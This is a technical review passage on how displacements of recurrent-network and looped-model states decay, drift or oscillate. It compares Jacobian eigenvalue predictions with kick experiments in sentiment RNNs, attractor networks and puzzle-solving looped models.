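They traced the excess to two modes with time constants of 19.57 and 6.63 tokens, both of which strongly affect the output. The linear output formula predicts that 36% of the slower mode's contribution and 5% of the faster one's remain after 20 tokens, and 8% and less than 0.1% after 50, which roughly agrees with the observed duration. Removing the two modes from the responses to "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful" reduced or eliminated the excess. The paper's text describes removing them from the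 state, while the figure caption describes removing them from the readout. Removing them from the readout would leave the network's dynamics unchanged, so it would be weaker evidence about cause.

The table sets out how far the study compared the linearized model with the decay of each displacement.

| Displacement | Decay in the full network | Matching modes | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
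| "Extremely", toy language | lasts one word | one very fast mode | direction, and effect of removing the mode |
| "Not", toy language | lasts four words | one oscillating pair | direction, and effect of removing the pair |
| Modifiers, Yelp reviews | mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens | no individual modes identified | no comparison with eigenvalues |
| Positive and negative words, Yelp reviews | excess fades in about 50 tokens | time constants of 19.57 and 6.63 tokens | approximate duration, and effect of removing the modes |

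Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not report a fitted decay rate beside the eigenvalue of the displaced mode in any of these cases. The values of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens come from the directions of greatest variance among the displaced states, which may not be eigenvectors and can each mix several modes. Projecting the same trajectories onto the left eigenvectors would have completed the test.

### Measuring the return after a direct kick

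Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, displaced the state directly, without using words. They trained 256-unit networks to compare the frequencies of two signals separated by a delay. The networks stored the first frequency as the amplitude of a slowly changing oscillation and did not form a line attractor.

Ichikawa and Kaneko added a random displacement to the state during the delay. The distance between the displaced and control runs was about the same with or without noise training, although they had expected the displacement to shrink more in noise-trained networks, which coped better with noise later. The displaced states did collapse onto fewer dimensions in the noise-trained networks. A shift along the oscillation's path changes its timing but leaves the amplitude, and therefore the memory, intact. Such a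 shift still increases the distance from the control run, so that distance is a poor measure of whether the stored value has survived.

A similar return occurs in networks that control agents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes and play simple video games. After some practice on a level, a network's state settled into a closed loop. When the researchers added a random displacement to the state at one step, the state soon returned to the loop in the mazes and many of the games. The return took much longer in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games with moving opponents or prey.

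Li and colleagues also ran networks from pairs of slightly different states for 1,000 steps and calculated the average rate at which the states separated. The rate was negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. The size of the rate may be less informative than its sign, because the formula adds the logarithms of successive separation ratios, and all the separations except the first and last cancel. For example, if the separation falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ in 20 steps and rounding error then keeps it there, the true time constant is 2.2 steps, but the average over 1,000 steps gives about 108.

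For one maze agent, they computed the Jacobian at 50 points around the loop and found that all the eigenvalues had negative real parts. They take this as proof that small displacements decay there, but negative real parts do not guarantee decay when the Jacobian is non-normal and changes from step to step. They did not use the eigenvalues to predict how long a displaced state should take to return.

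*Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) reports how quickly displaced states return to the slow manifold in reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with fixed internal weights. In tests of 200-unit networks on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, displacements away from the slow manifold shrank to 54% of their size or less per step, averaged over 16 steps, which corresponds to a time constant of at most 1.6 steps. Over windows of eight steps or more, the displacements' average growth rate was negative at every sampled point, though they could still grow briefly at first.

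Looped language models differ in whether they shrink disturbances to their state. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured the factor by which noise in the state grows or shrinks at each iteration. The factor was 0.892 in Huginn-0125, so 2.6% of a disturbance would remain after the model's 32 iterations. In Sona it was 1.067, which would enlarge a disturbance by 68% over eight iterations. The paper concludes that Huginn had learned to contract its state. However, the factor is an average over directions, so some directions may still expand.

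*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* examined the Jacobian at 750 states that its puzzle-solving models had visited. At 62.1% of them, a displacement in the direction of the state's own motion shrank while one in some other direction grew. The largest one-step growth factor was above 1 at every state. Some of that growth may be transient, so a displacement experiment has to follow the displacement for more than one step.

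### Small kicks that change the answer

Even without interacting with later words, a displacement that barely affects the readout at first can grow until it determines the output. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this with linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. If training favours small weights, the best solution for a delay at least as long as a unit's time constant is essentially a line attractor, with recurrent weights W = αccᵀ, where c is the readout vector and α is just below 1. A displacement perpendicular to c then decays as e^(−t) and never reaches the output.

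If training favours low activity, the best networks behave more like a chain that amplifies the signal as it travels towards the readout at the end. A small displacement near the start of the chain has no visible effect on the output at first, but it has grown large by the time the network answers. Qian and Pehlevan define a sensitivity vector q(t), whose dot product with a displacement at time t gives the resulting change in the final output. If x(t) is the state that stores the number 1, they prove that q(t)·x(t) = 1 throughout the delay. When x has length 0.1, q must therefore have length at least 10. A displacement of length 0.1 in the most sensitive direction then changes the answer by at least 1, which is as large as the stored number.

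A related effect appears in nonlinear networks trained to match a signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice choosing between left and right. During the delay before a "go" cue, the state was displaced either along the direction that separates the two choices or along low-activity directions perpendicular to those that encode the task. In networks trained with more pressure to keep activity low, displacements along some of the low-activity directions became much more effective at flipping the choice. A low-activity direction is not necessarily a fast eigenvector, so this result does not contradict the prediction for fast modes. It does show that a direction can be important even if the state seldom moves along it.

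The full linear response, w·Jᵗδ, includes this kind of amplification but omits the way "not" changes the next word. The four-run comparison separates the two effects. Linear amplification appears in the run with only the kick and cancels from the combination of scores, while a changed response to input does not cancel. In the mouse-choice networks, the "go" cue arrives after the kick, so both effects could contribute to a flip. Repeating the kicks without the cue would show how much the network amplifies them on its own.

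## Displacements along slow directions and drift on line attractors

A displacement along a line attractor should outlast a displacement in any other direction. This persistence explains how the network remembers, but it is the hardest prediction to test because the experimenter has to distinguish between eigenvalues that change the displacement by only 0.1% or 0.2% per step. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 1,000 steps, and one of 0.998 gives about 500. After a 175-word review, 84% of the displacement should remain in the first case and 70% in the second. If the true eigenvalue is 1.001, the displacement should have grown by 19%.

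A displacement along the line also leaves the state at a different slow point, with its own Jacobian and residual. After a displacement along a fast direction, the state soon returns to the point where the analyst computed the Jacobian.

### What the slow eigenvalue measures

Let θ be the position along the line, measured as a distance, and let v(θ) be the distance that the state drifts in one step at that position without input. If the control run is at θ and the kicked run is at θ + s, the difference between them after one step is

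s + v(θ + s) − v(θ).

For a small s this is close to s(1 + v′(θ)), so the slow eigenvalue is approximately 1 + v′(θ). It gives the slope of the drift along the line but doesn't measure the drift itself. Where neighbouring states all drift at the same velocity, the eigenvalue is 1 and the kicked run stays the same distance from the control run, even if both are losing the stored value. The experimenter therefore has to report how far the control run moves as well as the difference between the runs.

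For a larger kick, the average of λ − 1 over the stretch between the two states determines how fast the difference between the runs initially shrinks. If the time constant is 500 steps at one end of that stretch and 2,000 at the other, the decay rates there are 0.002 and 0.0005 per step. If the rate changes linearly in between, the average is 0.00125, and the difference initially shrinks with a time constant of 800 steps.

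The same relation limits where a line attractor can have fixed points. If λ is 0.999 everywhere along a line, v falls by 0.001 for each unit of distance, so the line can have only one fixed point. Every other point is a slow point, and a state one unit away drifts toward the fixed point at 0.001 per step. If a line has two stable fixed points, the drift must change direction between them, at a point that repels states along the line. Every point on a line can be a fixed point only if the eigenvalue is exactly 1 along the whole line.

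### The sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four recurrent designs (LSTM, GRU, an update-gate network and a plain network without gates) on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the best network for each combination of design and dataset, and nearly all had a line attractor. One exception was the plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. None of the four designs matched the bag-of-words model's 88.53% accuracy on IMDB, which also fits a mechanism that mostly adds up the contributions of individual words.

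In one experiment with large displacements, they started the Yelp LSTM at random states taken from test reviews and ran it without input. The change per step, as a fraction of the state's length, approached zero within a few steps. This is good evidence that the state quickly returns to the line, but weak evidence that it stops moving once there, because a change of 0.1% per step would look like zero on most plots. Over 175 steps in a constant direction, that change would add up to 17.5% of the state's length.

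The eigenvector directions agree well with a line attractor. At every fixed point, the slowest right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points, so displacing the state in that direction moves it along the attractor. Positive and negative words had dot products of opposite sign with the slowest left eigenvector, and neutral words had dot products near zero. The linearized model therefore accounts for which words change the stored score and in which direction.

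The time constants are less conclusive. The slowest one ranged from hundreds to thousands of tokens along the curve, so a displacement could easily move the state to a point where the predicted time constant is very different. The formula also takes the absolute value of ln|λ|, so it gives about 1,000 tokens whether |λ| is 0.999 or 1.001. A plot of time constants therefore cannot show whether neighbouring states converge, as they do at 0.999, or separate, as they do at 1.001.

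In a 100-unit network, the search cutoff permits a residual of 0.001 per step, which could move the state by 0.175 over a 175-step review. A displacement of 0.1 along a direction with a time constant of 1,000 steps would decay by only 0.016 in that time. Subtracting the control run from the displaced run removes only the drift common to both.

The linear model's one-step error of about 10% and its divergence over many steps do not answer the question either. Both include errors from linearizing the response to each word and from linearizing at a fixed point some distance from the state. Neither error affects a small displacement of a state that is already on the line and receives no words. A direct test would start at several positions along the curve, displace the state in both directions along the slow eigenvector, and run the network for about 1,000 steps without words. The study does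 not include such a run.

### A plane of slow points

Sussillo and Barak measured drift more directly in a 100-unit network that computes a moving average. The network receives one-second pulses, 5 to 30 seconds apart, with random heights between −1 and 1. After each pulse it must output the average of the last two heights, so it has to store two numbers. Its slow points form a two-dimensional sheet. At each point, two modes have eigenvalues of approximately zero, which makes them slow in continuous time, and the other 98 modes decay quickly.

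The search also found two points on the sheet with q of about 10⁻²¹, which Sussillo and Barak treat as true fixed points. One attracts states from every direction along the sheet, while the other attracts along one direction and repels along another. To see how these points shape the drift, Sussillo and Barak started the network at slow points across the sheet and ran it for 1,000 seconds. The two fixed points organized the flow of the states. A normal trial lasts only about 30 seconds, and states on the sheet hardly move in that time.

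These runs measure the drift v. They could also have tested the eigenvalues by comparing how quickly neighbouring runs converged or separated, but Sussillo and Barak did not report that comparison.

Sussillo and Barak tested whether a set of linear models could replace the network. At each time step, their *switching linear model* finds the closest of 2,000 slow points and uses that point's Jacobian and residual to move the state. Choosing the point again at each step accounts for the change in the Jacobian as a displaced state moves. The points had q just below 10⁻¹⁰, which they describe as a compromise because a stricter cutoff improves each linear model but covers less of the sheet.

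For each test, they ran the full network through a one-second pulse, because the input was too strong to linearize. They then ran the network and the switching model for 20 seconds from the same state. In that time, the previous pulse height has to move into the place of the older one, and the new height has to move into the place the previous one left. The mean squared difference between the two systems was 0.074 for the first transfer and 0.0067 for the second, or typical errors of 0.27 and 0.08 for pulse heights between −1 and 1.

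The residuals are unlikely to have caused these errors, because at q = 10⁻¹⁰ the state moves at 0.000014 per second, or about 0.0003 in 20 seconds. The errors probably arise soon after the pulse, when the state is far from the sheet and the linear models are least accurate. A small error during the return puts the state at the wrong place on the sheet, where nothing corrects it. These errors are therefore better evidence about the return to the sheet than about persistence along it. A kick that starts and ends on the sheet would be a much cleaner test of persistence.

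Smith and colleagues say the main difficulties with this kind of reconstruction are choosing the expansion point and keeping errors from accumulating. Their companion model lets the expansion point vary continuously instead of jumping between stored points.

### A ghost worked through

The two-variable ghost from the opening section shows how a slow direction can go wrong even when the Jacobian is correct. At the ghost, the Jacobian is

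[[−1, 1], [1, −1]].

The direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue −2. Both the preprint and the journal version of Sussillo and Barak's paper give the second eigenvalue as −√2. This must be a slip, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is −2 here. A small displacement along (1, −1) would reveal the error, because 14% of it would remain after one unit of time, rather than the 24% expected from −√2.

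The slow direction has a correct eigenvalue and a worse forecast. Let s be the distance from the ghost along (1, 1). Substituting this displacement into the original equations gives its velocity along the slow direction:

ds/dt = −(a + s²/2)/√2.

The constant part, −a/√2, comes from the residual. The linear part is zero, so curvature is the lowest-order term that varies with position. With a = 0.01, the curvature term equals the constant term at s = 0.14, so the state moves twice as fast there as at the ghost.

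The slope of this velocity is −s/√2, which is zero at the ghost, negative on the side where the state arrives, and positive on the side where it leaves. Neighbouring states therefore converge as they approach the ghost and separate afterward. The table compares the solution of the equation above from s = 0 with the linear model, including its residual, to show how quickly the eigenvalue of zero becomes misleading.

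| Time | Control position, linear model | Control position, with curvature | Growth of a tiny kick, linear model | Growth of a tiny kick, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.035 | −0.036 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −0.071 | −0.077 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 20 | −0.141 | −0.220 | 1 | 3.43 |

After ten units of time, the linear model is still within 10% of the control run's position, but the kick has grown by 30% instead of staying constant as the model predicts. A linear model can therefore match the control run well and still mispredict the kick. The product of the Jacobians along the control run would predict that growth correctly.

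In this equation, a state takes about 2π/√a units of time to pass the ghost, or about 63 units when a = 0.01. The passage takes ten times longer when a is a hundred times smaller.

When a changes from 0.01 to −0.01, two fixed points appear. The one at x₁ = x₂ = 0.6 is stable, with a slow eigenvalue of −0.095, and the one at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4 is a saddle, with an unstable eigenvalue of +0.105. The curve along which states drifted past the ghost remains, but some states now come to rest on it. Trained networks that store continuous quantities often have many such pairs of fixed points along a similar curve.

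### Stable points and saddles on a slow manifold

An exact line attractor almost never survives a small change to the weights. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

With w = 1, every state on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 between the two axes stays where it is, and the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Lowering both inhibitory weights to 0.99 changes the slow eigenvalue to −0.01, so states on the line slide toward its middle with a time constant of 100. Raising the weights to 1.01 changes it to +0.01, so states slide toward the ends, where only one unit is active. A 1% change in the weights therefore turns a permanent memory into one that drifts.

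This example is exactly linear while both units are active, so one Jacobian gives the correct drift for a displacement of any size up to the threshold. In networks with smooth units, however, the slope of the drift usually varies along the line.

The curve itself survives the change. Ságodi and colleagues apply a theorem by Neil Fenichel to continuous attractors, which are lines, rings or larger sets of fixed points. The theorem requires the set to be bounded and connected, and displacements away from it to decay at a rate that stays above some positive minimum everywhere. If the equations then change by a sufficiently small amount ε, a set of the same shape, called a *slow manifold*, remains within a constant multiple of ε of the original. It still attracts states from outside, and states on it move along it at a speed proportional to ε. The theorem does not determine the pattern of movement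 on the manifold or how small ε must be in a particular network.

The moving-average network showed this behavior long before that application of the theorem. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to its recurrent weights, the sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but its points became less slow and the output drifted. The mean squared error still averaged below 0.01.

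On a ring, the theory allows two patterns: either stable points and saddles alternate around it, or the state circulates without stopping. Ságodi and colleagues found both patterns in artificially disturbed models and in trained networks. They trained ten networks for each combination of three activation functions and three sizes, on tasks that required storing an angle or updating it from a velocity signal. To identify the pattern, they fitted a closed curve to the slow parts of long runs and looked for positions where the flow along the curve changed direction. This procedure measures v(θ) around the whole ring, which a single Jacobian does not. The most common pattern was alternating stable points and saddles.

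Averaged over starting positions, the drift from the stored value after time t is at most t times the highest speed on the slow manifold. The trained networks stayed within this limit over the 256 steps used in training. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different errors later, because they had different numbers of stable points. In a network with alternating stable and unstable points, a stored angle eventually moves to the stable point in its basin, while in a circulating network it can end up on the opposite side of the ring.

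A hypothetical ring with eight stable points shows what this means for a kick. The angle drifts by −0.001 sin(8θ) radians per step, so two neighboring stable points are at 0 and 0.785 radians, with a saddle between them at 0.393. The control run starts at 0.35 and the kicked run at 0.43, just beyond the saddle. The table gives several predictions for the difference between the runs after 256 steps.

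| Basis of the prediction | Difference after 256 steps, in radians |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue at a stable point | 0.01 |
| Eigenvalue of 1 | 0.08 |
| Eigenvalue at the saddle | 0.62 |
| Highest speed on the ring | at most 0.59 |
| Drift along the whole ring | 0.45 |

The eigenvalue at the saddle correctly predicts that the difference will grow, but not that its growth will slow as the states approach stable points. After 1,000 steps the difference is 0.78, almost ten times the initial displacement, and it stays there. If both runs had started on the same side of the saddle, the difference would eventually have vanished. The Jacobian at the nearest stable point would then have given the right decay rate once both states were close to that point.

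An experimenter who finds a discrepancy along a slow direction should therefore check whether the control and kicked runs lie on different sides of a saddle. If they do, shortening the kick until both runs lie on the same side tests the local Jacobian, while keeping the longer kick tests a model of the whole manifold.

### Reduced nonlinear models

One way to build such a model is to keep only the slow coordinates but let their equations be nonlinear. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* does this with *spectral submanifolds*. Each is a curve or surface that leaves a fixed point along selected eigenvectors and then bends with the network's actual dynamics. A state that starts on it stays on it. An algorithm uses simulated runs of the network to fit the submanifold's shape and a polynomial equation for how the state moves along it.

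For a single slow coordinate η, the fitted equation has the form

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + …

The first coefficient is the eigenvalue at the fixed point. The others describe how the slope changes farther away, so the equation can have more than one fixed point. In the ghost example with a = −0.01, such a curve would run from the stable point to the saddle. With a = +0.01, the slow passage remains, but there is no nearby fixed point from which to start the curve. The method needs at least one fixed point whose position is approximately known.

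The paper applies the method to a network of 100 units that receives two sensory signals and a cue telling it which one to judge. Earlier researchers had explained this network with a line attractor. According to the fitted model, when the sensory signals are off, the supposed line is a slow curve leading to one stable point. States on the curve appear to be at rest because they are already close to that point. When the signals are on, the curve has two stable points, one for each decision, with an unstable point between them. The signals move the unstable point along the curve, which enlarges one decision's basin of attraction and shrinks the other's.

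A linear model at the unstable point predicts only that a kick will push the state away, while the nonlinear model also predicts where the state will end up. With the signals on, a fifth-order polynomial reproduced test runs with a normalized error of about 0.03. With the signals off, a third-order model had an error of about 0.05. These errors cover whole runs rather than the difference between a kicked and a control run, so they do not measure how accurately the model would predict the decay of a kick. The same polynomial could make that prediction without new fitting.

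The paper also examines a network of 256 units that had appeared to store an angle on a ring attractor. The fitted model has one stable and one unstable fixed point, and two paths around the ring lead from the unstable point to the stable one. If this is right, the network cannot store most angles permanently, because they drift to the stable point if the delay is long enough. Displacing the state across the unstable point would send it around the ring the other way. The difference from the control run would grow at first, then disappear when both runs reached the stable point. However, the model's error on test runs was on the order of 0.1, larger than for the decision network.

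This ring has far fewer fixed points than many of the rings Ságodi and colleagues found. The tasks and training differed, so the results are compatible. We can't predict how an angle will drift just from knowing that a network stores it.

### Drift measurements from 2026

Mo's experiment, which added small defects to networks that store two angles, comes closest to a full test of slow decay. The median agreement between measured and predicted half-lives was close, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.9996.

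Two features of the experiment made agreement easier. Mo designed the defects so that the chosen memory remained an exact fixed point, which eliminates the residual there. These figures also exclude every case in which any displaced state had not halved its distance by the end of the simulation, so the slowest memories are missing. Adding 15 cases in which only some states had halved their distance lowered the correlation to 0.979, with a median ratio of 1.006. The linearization is accurate for memories that faded within the simulation, but whether it is as accurate for those that lasted longer remains open.

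Mo also shows how memory can fail without any sign of decay in the eigenvalues. Suppose a defect moves a stored angle at a speed of 0.001(1 + 0.5 cos θ) radians per step. The speed is never zero, so there is no resting point, and after 256 steps the angle has moved by between 0.13 and 0.38 radians. The distance between two nearby states stays proportional to their speed, so it can grow or shrink by up to a factor of three, but it returns to its original value after each full turn. Its average growth rate is therefore zero, as in a perfect memory. Subtracting the control run conceals this failure.

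Two networks with equally large weight errors can have very different time constants, because the effect of an error also depends on how it acts on the state. An error that acts directly along the memory changes the slow decay rate in proportion to its size. One that pushes the state off the memory and then back changes the rate in proportion to the square of its size, divided by the gap between slow and fast modes. With couplings of 0.01 in each direction and a gap of 0.17, typical of Mo's trained networks, this indirect change is about 0.0006, compared with 0.01 for a direct error of the same size.

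Noise causes another kind of drift, even when the eigenvalue is exactly 1. Each random disturbance moves the state slightly along the memory and nothing brings it back, so the errors spread over time. Mo used the size of the noise and the geometry of the stored angles to predict how fast they should spread. The prediction's median error was 3.3% in long runs without input.

Gu and colleagues tested networks for up to 2,048 steps, far longer than in training. When the task was to update an angle from a velocity signal, GRUs and LSTMs divided the ring into separate basins. The stable point in each basin pulled the state back, which caused small rounding errors but limited the long-term error. The networks with divisive inhibition had a flatter ring, and their error kept growing, which Gu and colleagues attribute to diffusion. A longer-lasting displacement can therefore be a sign of less reliable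 memory if the network has to operate with noise.

An experimenter can separate diffusion from deterministic drift by repeating each run from the same state with different random numbers. The average movement estimates the drift, and the spread around the average shows the diffusion. A single run with the noise off provides another check on the drift.

These calculations become harder when real inputs keep moving the state. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) compares an analysis based on one fixed Jacobian with the exact product of Jacobians along real input sequences. The network classified handwritten digits from pixels presented one at a time in shuffled order. The fixed-Jacobian analysis predicted almost no growth or decay. Across 100 test sequences, the size of the exact product changed by an average of about 6% over 783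 steps, compared with about 23% before training.

An average change of 6% over 783 steps corresponds to a time constant of about 12,500 steps, so the fixed Jacobian was a good guide to typical behaviour. But the rate's standard deviation across sequences was almost as large as its average, and the change would be about 13% for a sequence one standard deviation above the average. The measurement also describes the overall size of the matrix product, which the most strongly amplified directions can dominate. To test one stored quantity, an experimenter would have to multiply the Jacobians by a displacement along that memory and compare the result with the effect of making that displacement in a run on the same inputs.

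## Displacements along oscillating modes

A complex pair of eigenvalues predicts how fast a displacement should grow or decay and how fast it should rotate. The earliest published comparison covered only the rotation, while a 2026 experiment on looped reasoning models covered both.

### A network that generates sine waves

Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to output a sine wave of amplitude 1. A constant input selected one of 51 frequencies, equally spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so the periods ranged from about 63 to about 10 time units. With the input kept on, they found a fixed point for every frequency in the middle of the loop that the state traces. The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside.

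At each of the 51 central points, the Jacobian had one unstable complex pair of eigenvalues and 198 stable directions. In continuous time, the imaginary part of an eigenvalue is the mode's frequency in radians per unit of time. The imaginary parts of the 51 unstable pairs closely matched the target frequencies.

This is surprising, because the loops lie far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak attribute the agreement to the linear term, which, as noted earlier, was at least twice the quadratic one. That alone would allow sizeable errors in frequency. A standard model of an oscillation that has only just become self-sustaining suggests another reason. Let a be the amplitude and φ the angle:

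da/dt = μa − ca³,  dφ/dt = ω − ba²,

where μ ± iω is the unstable pair and b and c are constants. The amplitude settles at √(μ/c), and the frequency there is ω − bμ/c. If the mode is only slightly unstable, as Sussillo and Barak describe theirs, μ is small and the frequency stays close to ω.

The same equations predict two rates that a kick experiment could measure. A small displacement from the fixed point should grow at rate μ, and a small change in the amplitude of the steady oscillation should decay at rate 2μ. With μ = 0.02, the time constants would be 50 and 25. Sussillo and Barak did not report either rate, so their result supports the predicted frequencies but does not test the predicted growth or decay.

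### Two looped reasoning models

Park and Rusch studied oscillations that die out as a model settles on an answer, using two looped models that solve puzzles such as difficult sudokus.

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first network, FPRM, which has 7 million parameters. It feeds the puzzle back in at every step and stops when the state changes by less than a set fraction of its size. The second, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 27 million parameters and couples two modules that update at different rates. Each step evaluates 2 layers in FPRM and 24 in HRM, so Park and Rusch report times in layer evaluations.

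In FPRM, the state can keep jumping back and forth around a solution after the answer has stopped changing, which keeps the model running. To prevent this, Movahedi and colleagues mix the old state with the newly computed one and lower the new state's weight, η, whenever the change per step stops shrinking. They prove that a small enough η makes the fixed point stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

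An eigenvalue of −1.02, for example, becomes −0.01 at η = 0.5, so a slowly growing oscillation disappears almost at once. The same mixing would prolong a decaying mode that rotates slowly. If the mode has magnitude 0.97 and turns 4 degrees per step, η = 0.5 lengthens its time constant from 33 steps to 64.

Park and Rusch found that the leading oscillating mode turned by a median of 179.7 degrees per step in FPRM, so it almost exactly reversed direction each time. In HRM, the median was 3.9 degrees.

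### Separating the oscillation from the rest of the state

Park and Rusch located the fixed point for a solved puzzle with Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to converge faster than plain iteration. They then computed the Jacobian J at the fixed point and took its leading mode, whose eigenvalue has the largest magnitude, r. They kept the fixed point only if this eigenvalue was real and negative or belonged to a complex pair.

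Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the mode's left eigenvectors. It has one column for a mode that flips and two for a complex pair. Then UᵀJ = SUᵀ, where S is a small matrix with the mode's eigenvalues. Any displacement δ from the fixed point splits into

u = Uᵀδ  and  e = δ − Uu.

Here u is the oscillating coordinate and e is the rest of the displacement. With Q = I − UUᵀ, which removes the part of a vector along U, one step of the linearized model gives

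u(t+1) = S u(t),  e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t),

where A = QJQ and B = QJU. The oscillation therefore drives the rest of the state through B, but the rest has no first-order effect on the oscillation.

In the experiment described earlier, Park and Rusch multiplied u by α = 1, ½ or 0, left e as it was, and restarted the unmodified network. Predicting the result requires a matrix P for which e − Pu evolves without any push from u. One step gives

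e(t+1) − P u(t+1) = A e(t) + (B − PS) u(t).

The right-hand side equals A(e(t) − P u(t)) if PS − AP = B. This is a Sylvester equation, and it has exactly one solution if A and S have no eigenvalue in common. Writing e and u for the values at the restart, before scaling, the rest of the state after k steps is Aᵏ(e − αPu) + αPSᵏu. In the run with α = 0 it is Aᵏe. The difference is the predicted response:

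Δe(k) = α(PSᵏ − AᵏP)u.

The first part, PSᵏu, is the motion that the oscillation forces on the rest of the state. The second part, −AᵏPu, is a transient. The two parts cancel at the restart because all the runs begin with the same e. After one step, the response is αBu.

The table shows a made-up case with one oscillating coordinate and one other coordinate. It uses S = −0.95, A = 0.8, B = 0.3, u = 1 and α = 1, which give P = −0.171.

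| Steps after restart | Forced part | Transient part | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.171 | 0.171 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.137 | 0.300 |
| 2 | −0.155 | 0.110 | −0.045 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.088 | 0.235 |
| 10 | −0.103 | 0.018 | −0.084 |
| 20 | −0.061 | 0.002 | −0.059 |
| 40 | −0.022 | below 0.001 | −0.022 |

Without the oscillation, a displacement of the other coordinate would shrink by 99% in 21 steps, whereas the forced part takes 90. Park and Rusch prove in general that if B and u are nonzero and every eigenvalue of A is smaller in magnitude than r, the rest of the state eventually decays at rate r too. The time it takes to come within a small distance d of the fixed point then grows like ln(1/d)/|ln r|. In the example, making d ten times smaller adds 45 steps, compared with 10 without the oscillation. If r is exactly 1, the rest of the state never settles.

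The delay comes from slow decay and does not depend on rotation. The decomposition works for any mode, so a slow mode with a positive real eigenvalue would delay the rest of the state in the same way.

### What scaling the left coordinate changes

Changing u along U also excites other modes, because U spans left eigenvectors. Adding the matrix P corrects this. The columns of U + P span the mode's right eigenvectors, since J(U + P) = (U + P)S. Displacing u along these columns would produce only the forced part, with no transient, and so would test the decay rate more cleanly.

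Both ways of scaling the mode remove it completely at α = 0, but they can leave very different amounts of other motion. If the model has run long enough for its transient to fade, e is close to Pu. Subtracting (U + P)u then puts the state almost exactly at the fixed point, while subtracting only Uu leaves Pu to decay.

In the example, the other coordinate would take 101 steps to fall below 0.001 with the oscillation present and 24 steps after Park and Rusch's intervention. If the oscillation were instead removed along the right eigenvector, the coordinate would already be below 0.001. The time saved by their intervention can therefore be less than the delay the slow mode causes.

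### Agreement with the full networks

In both models, the measured size of the response was close to the size predicted from the Jacobian. In FPRM, the response followed the predicted alternating decay and halved when α was reduced from 1 to ½. In HRM, the response rotated as it decayed, as predicted. The predictions used no parameters fitted to the later run.

Park and Rusch show the agreement in plots but do not report an average error or the number of fixed points tested in the text, so readers can't tell how the typical error compares between models. The plots of predicted against measured response show only the length of each response, so a response of the right size in the wrong direction would still appear to agree. The time courses provide some evidence about direction.

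The third prediction was how much sooner the state should settle if the oscillation is removed. Park and Rusch counted a state as settled once it came within 0.001 of the fixed point and stayed there for about 96 layer evaluations, or 48 steps of FPRM and 4 of HRM. The measured reductions in settling time were again close to the predicted ones, and removing the oscillation did not change the answer.

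The table gives the medians from their analysis of the leading modes and the share of sudokus for which they found a correct fixed point. The margin is the difference between r and the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A.

| | FPRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudokus with a correct fixed point found | 90.4% | 55.2% |
| Median margin | 0.0176 | 0.035 |
| Smallest margin | 0.00022 | 0.00015 |
| Median settling time, in layer evaluations | 218 | 768 |
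| Median with the leading mode factored out | 162 | 672 |
| Reduction | 26% | 12.5% |

The median settling time falls from 109 to 81 steps for FPRM and from 32 to 28 steps for HRM. The leading mode accounts for a noticeable part of the delay, but most of the settling time remains.

The typical HRM run is a weak test of frequency. If one step of the linearized map is a full pass of 24 layer evaluations, a mode that turns 3.9 degrees per step completes only about a third of a turn in 32 steps. FPRM's mode reverses about a hundred times before the state settles, so any error in its angle has much longer to build up.

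The rest of the state inherits the slow rate only after the transient has become small relative to the oscillation, which takes longer when the margin is smaller. If r is close to 1, the transient shrinks by a factor of e relative to the oscillation in about 56 steps with a margin of 0.0176. With a margin of 0.00022, this takes about 4,500 steps, far longer than a typical run, so the model may never reach the stage where the inherited rate applies. The full formula for Δe(k) still holds before then.

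The selection also favours cases where linearization should work. Park and Rusch started inside the linear range and tested only fixed points that decode to the correct answer. Their solver found none for almost half the sudokus in HRM. The agreement therefore doesn't show how kicks behave when a model is failing.

Park and Rusch's own network, QRR, is symmetric in that rotating a token's state by any phase rotates its next state by the same phase. In a frame that rotates with the state, each of these phase directions has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. QRR has other oscillating modes, but no isolated slow one dominates. Factoring out the leading mode shortens the median settling time only from 138 layer evaluations to 130.

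### Suppressing the oscillation before the answer settles

Near a solution, the oscillation in FPRM seems only to cause delay, but earlier in the run it may help the model find the answer. To test this, Park and Rusch estimated the alternating direction from the model's recent updates, then halved the part of every later update that lay along it. Unlike a kick, this intervention continued for the rest of the run.

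| Intervention | Change in final accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation suppressed before the answer settled | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Non-oscillating direction suppressed equally, same stage | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Oscillation suppressed after the answer settled | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

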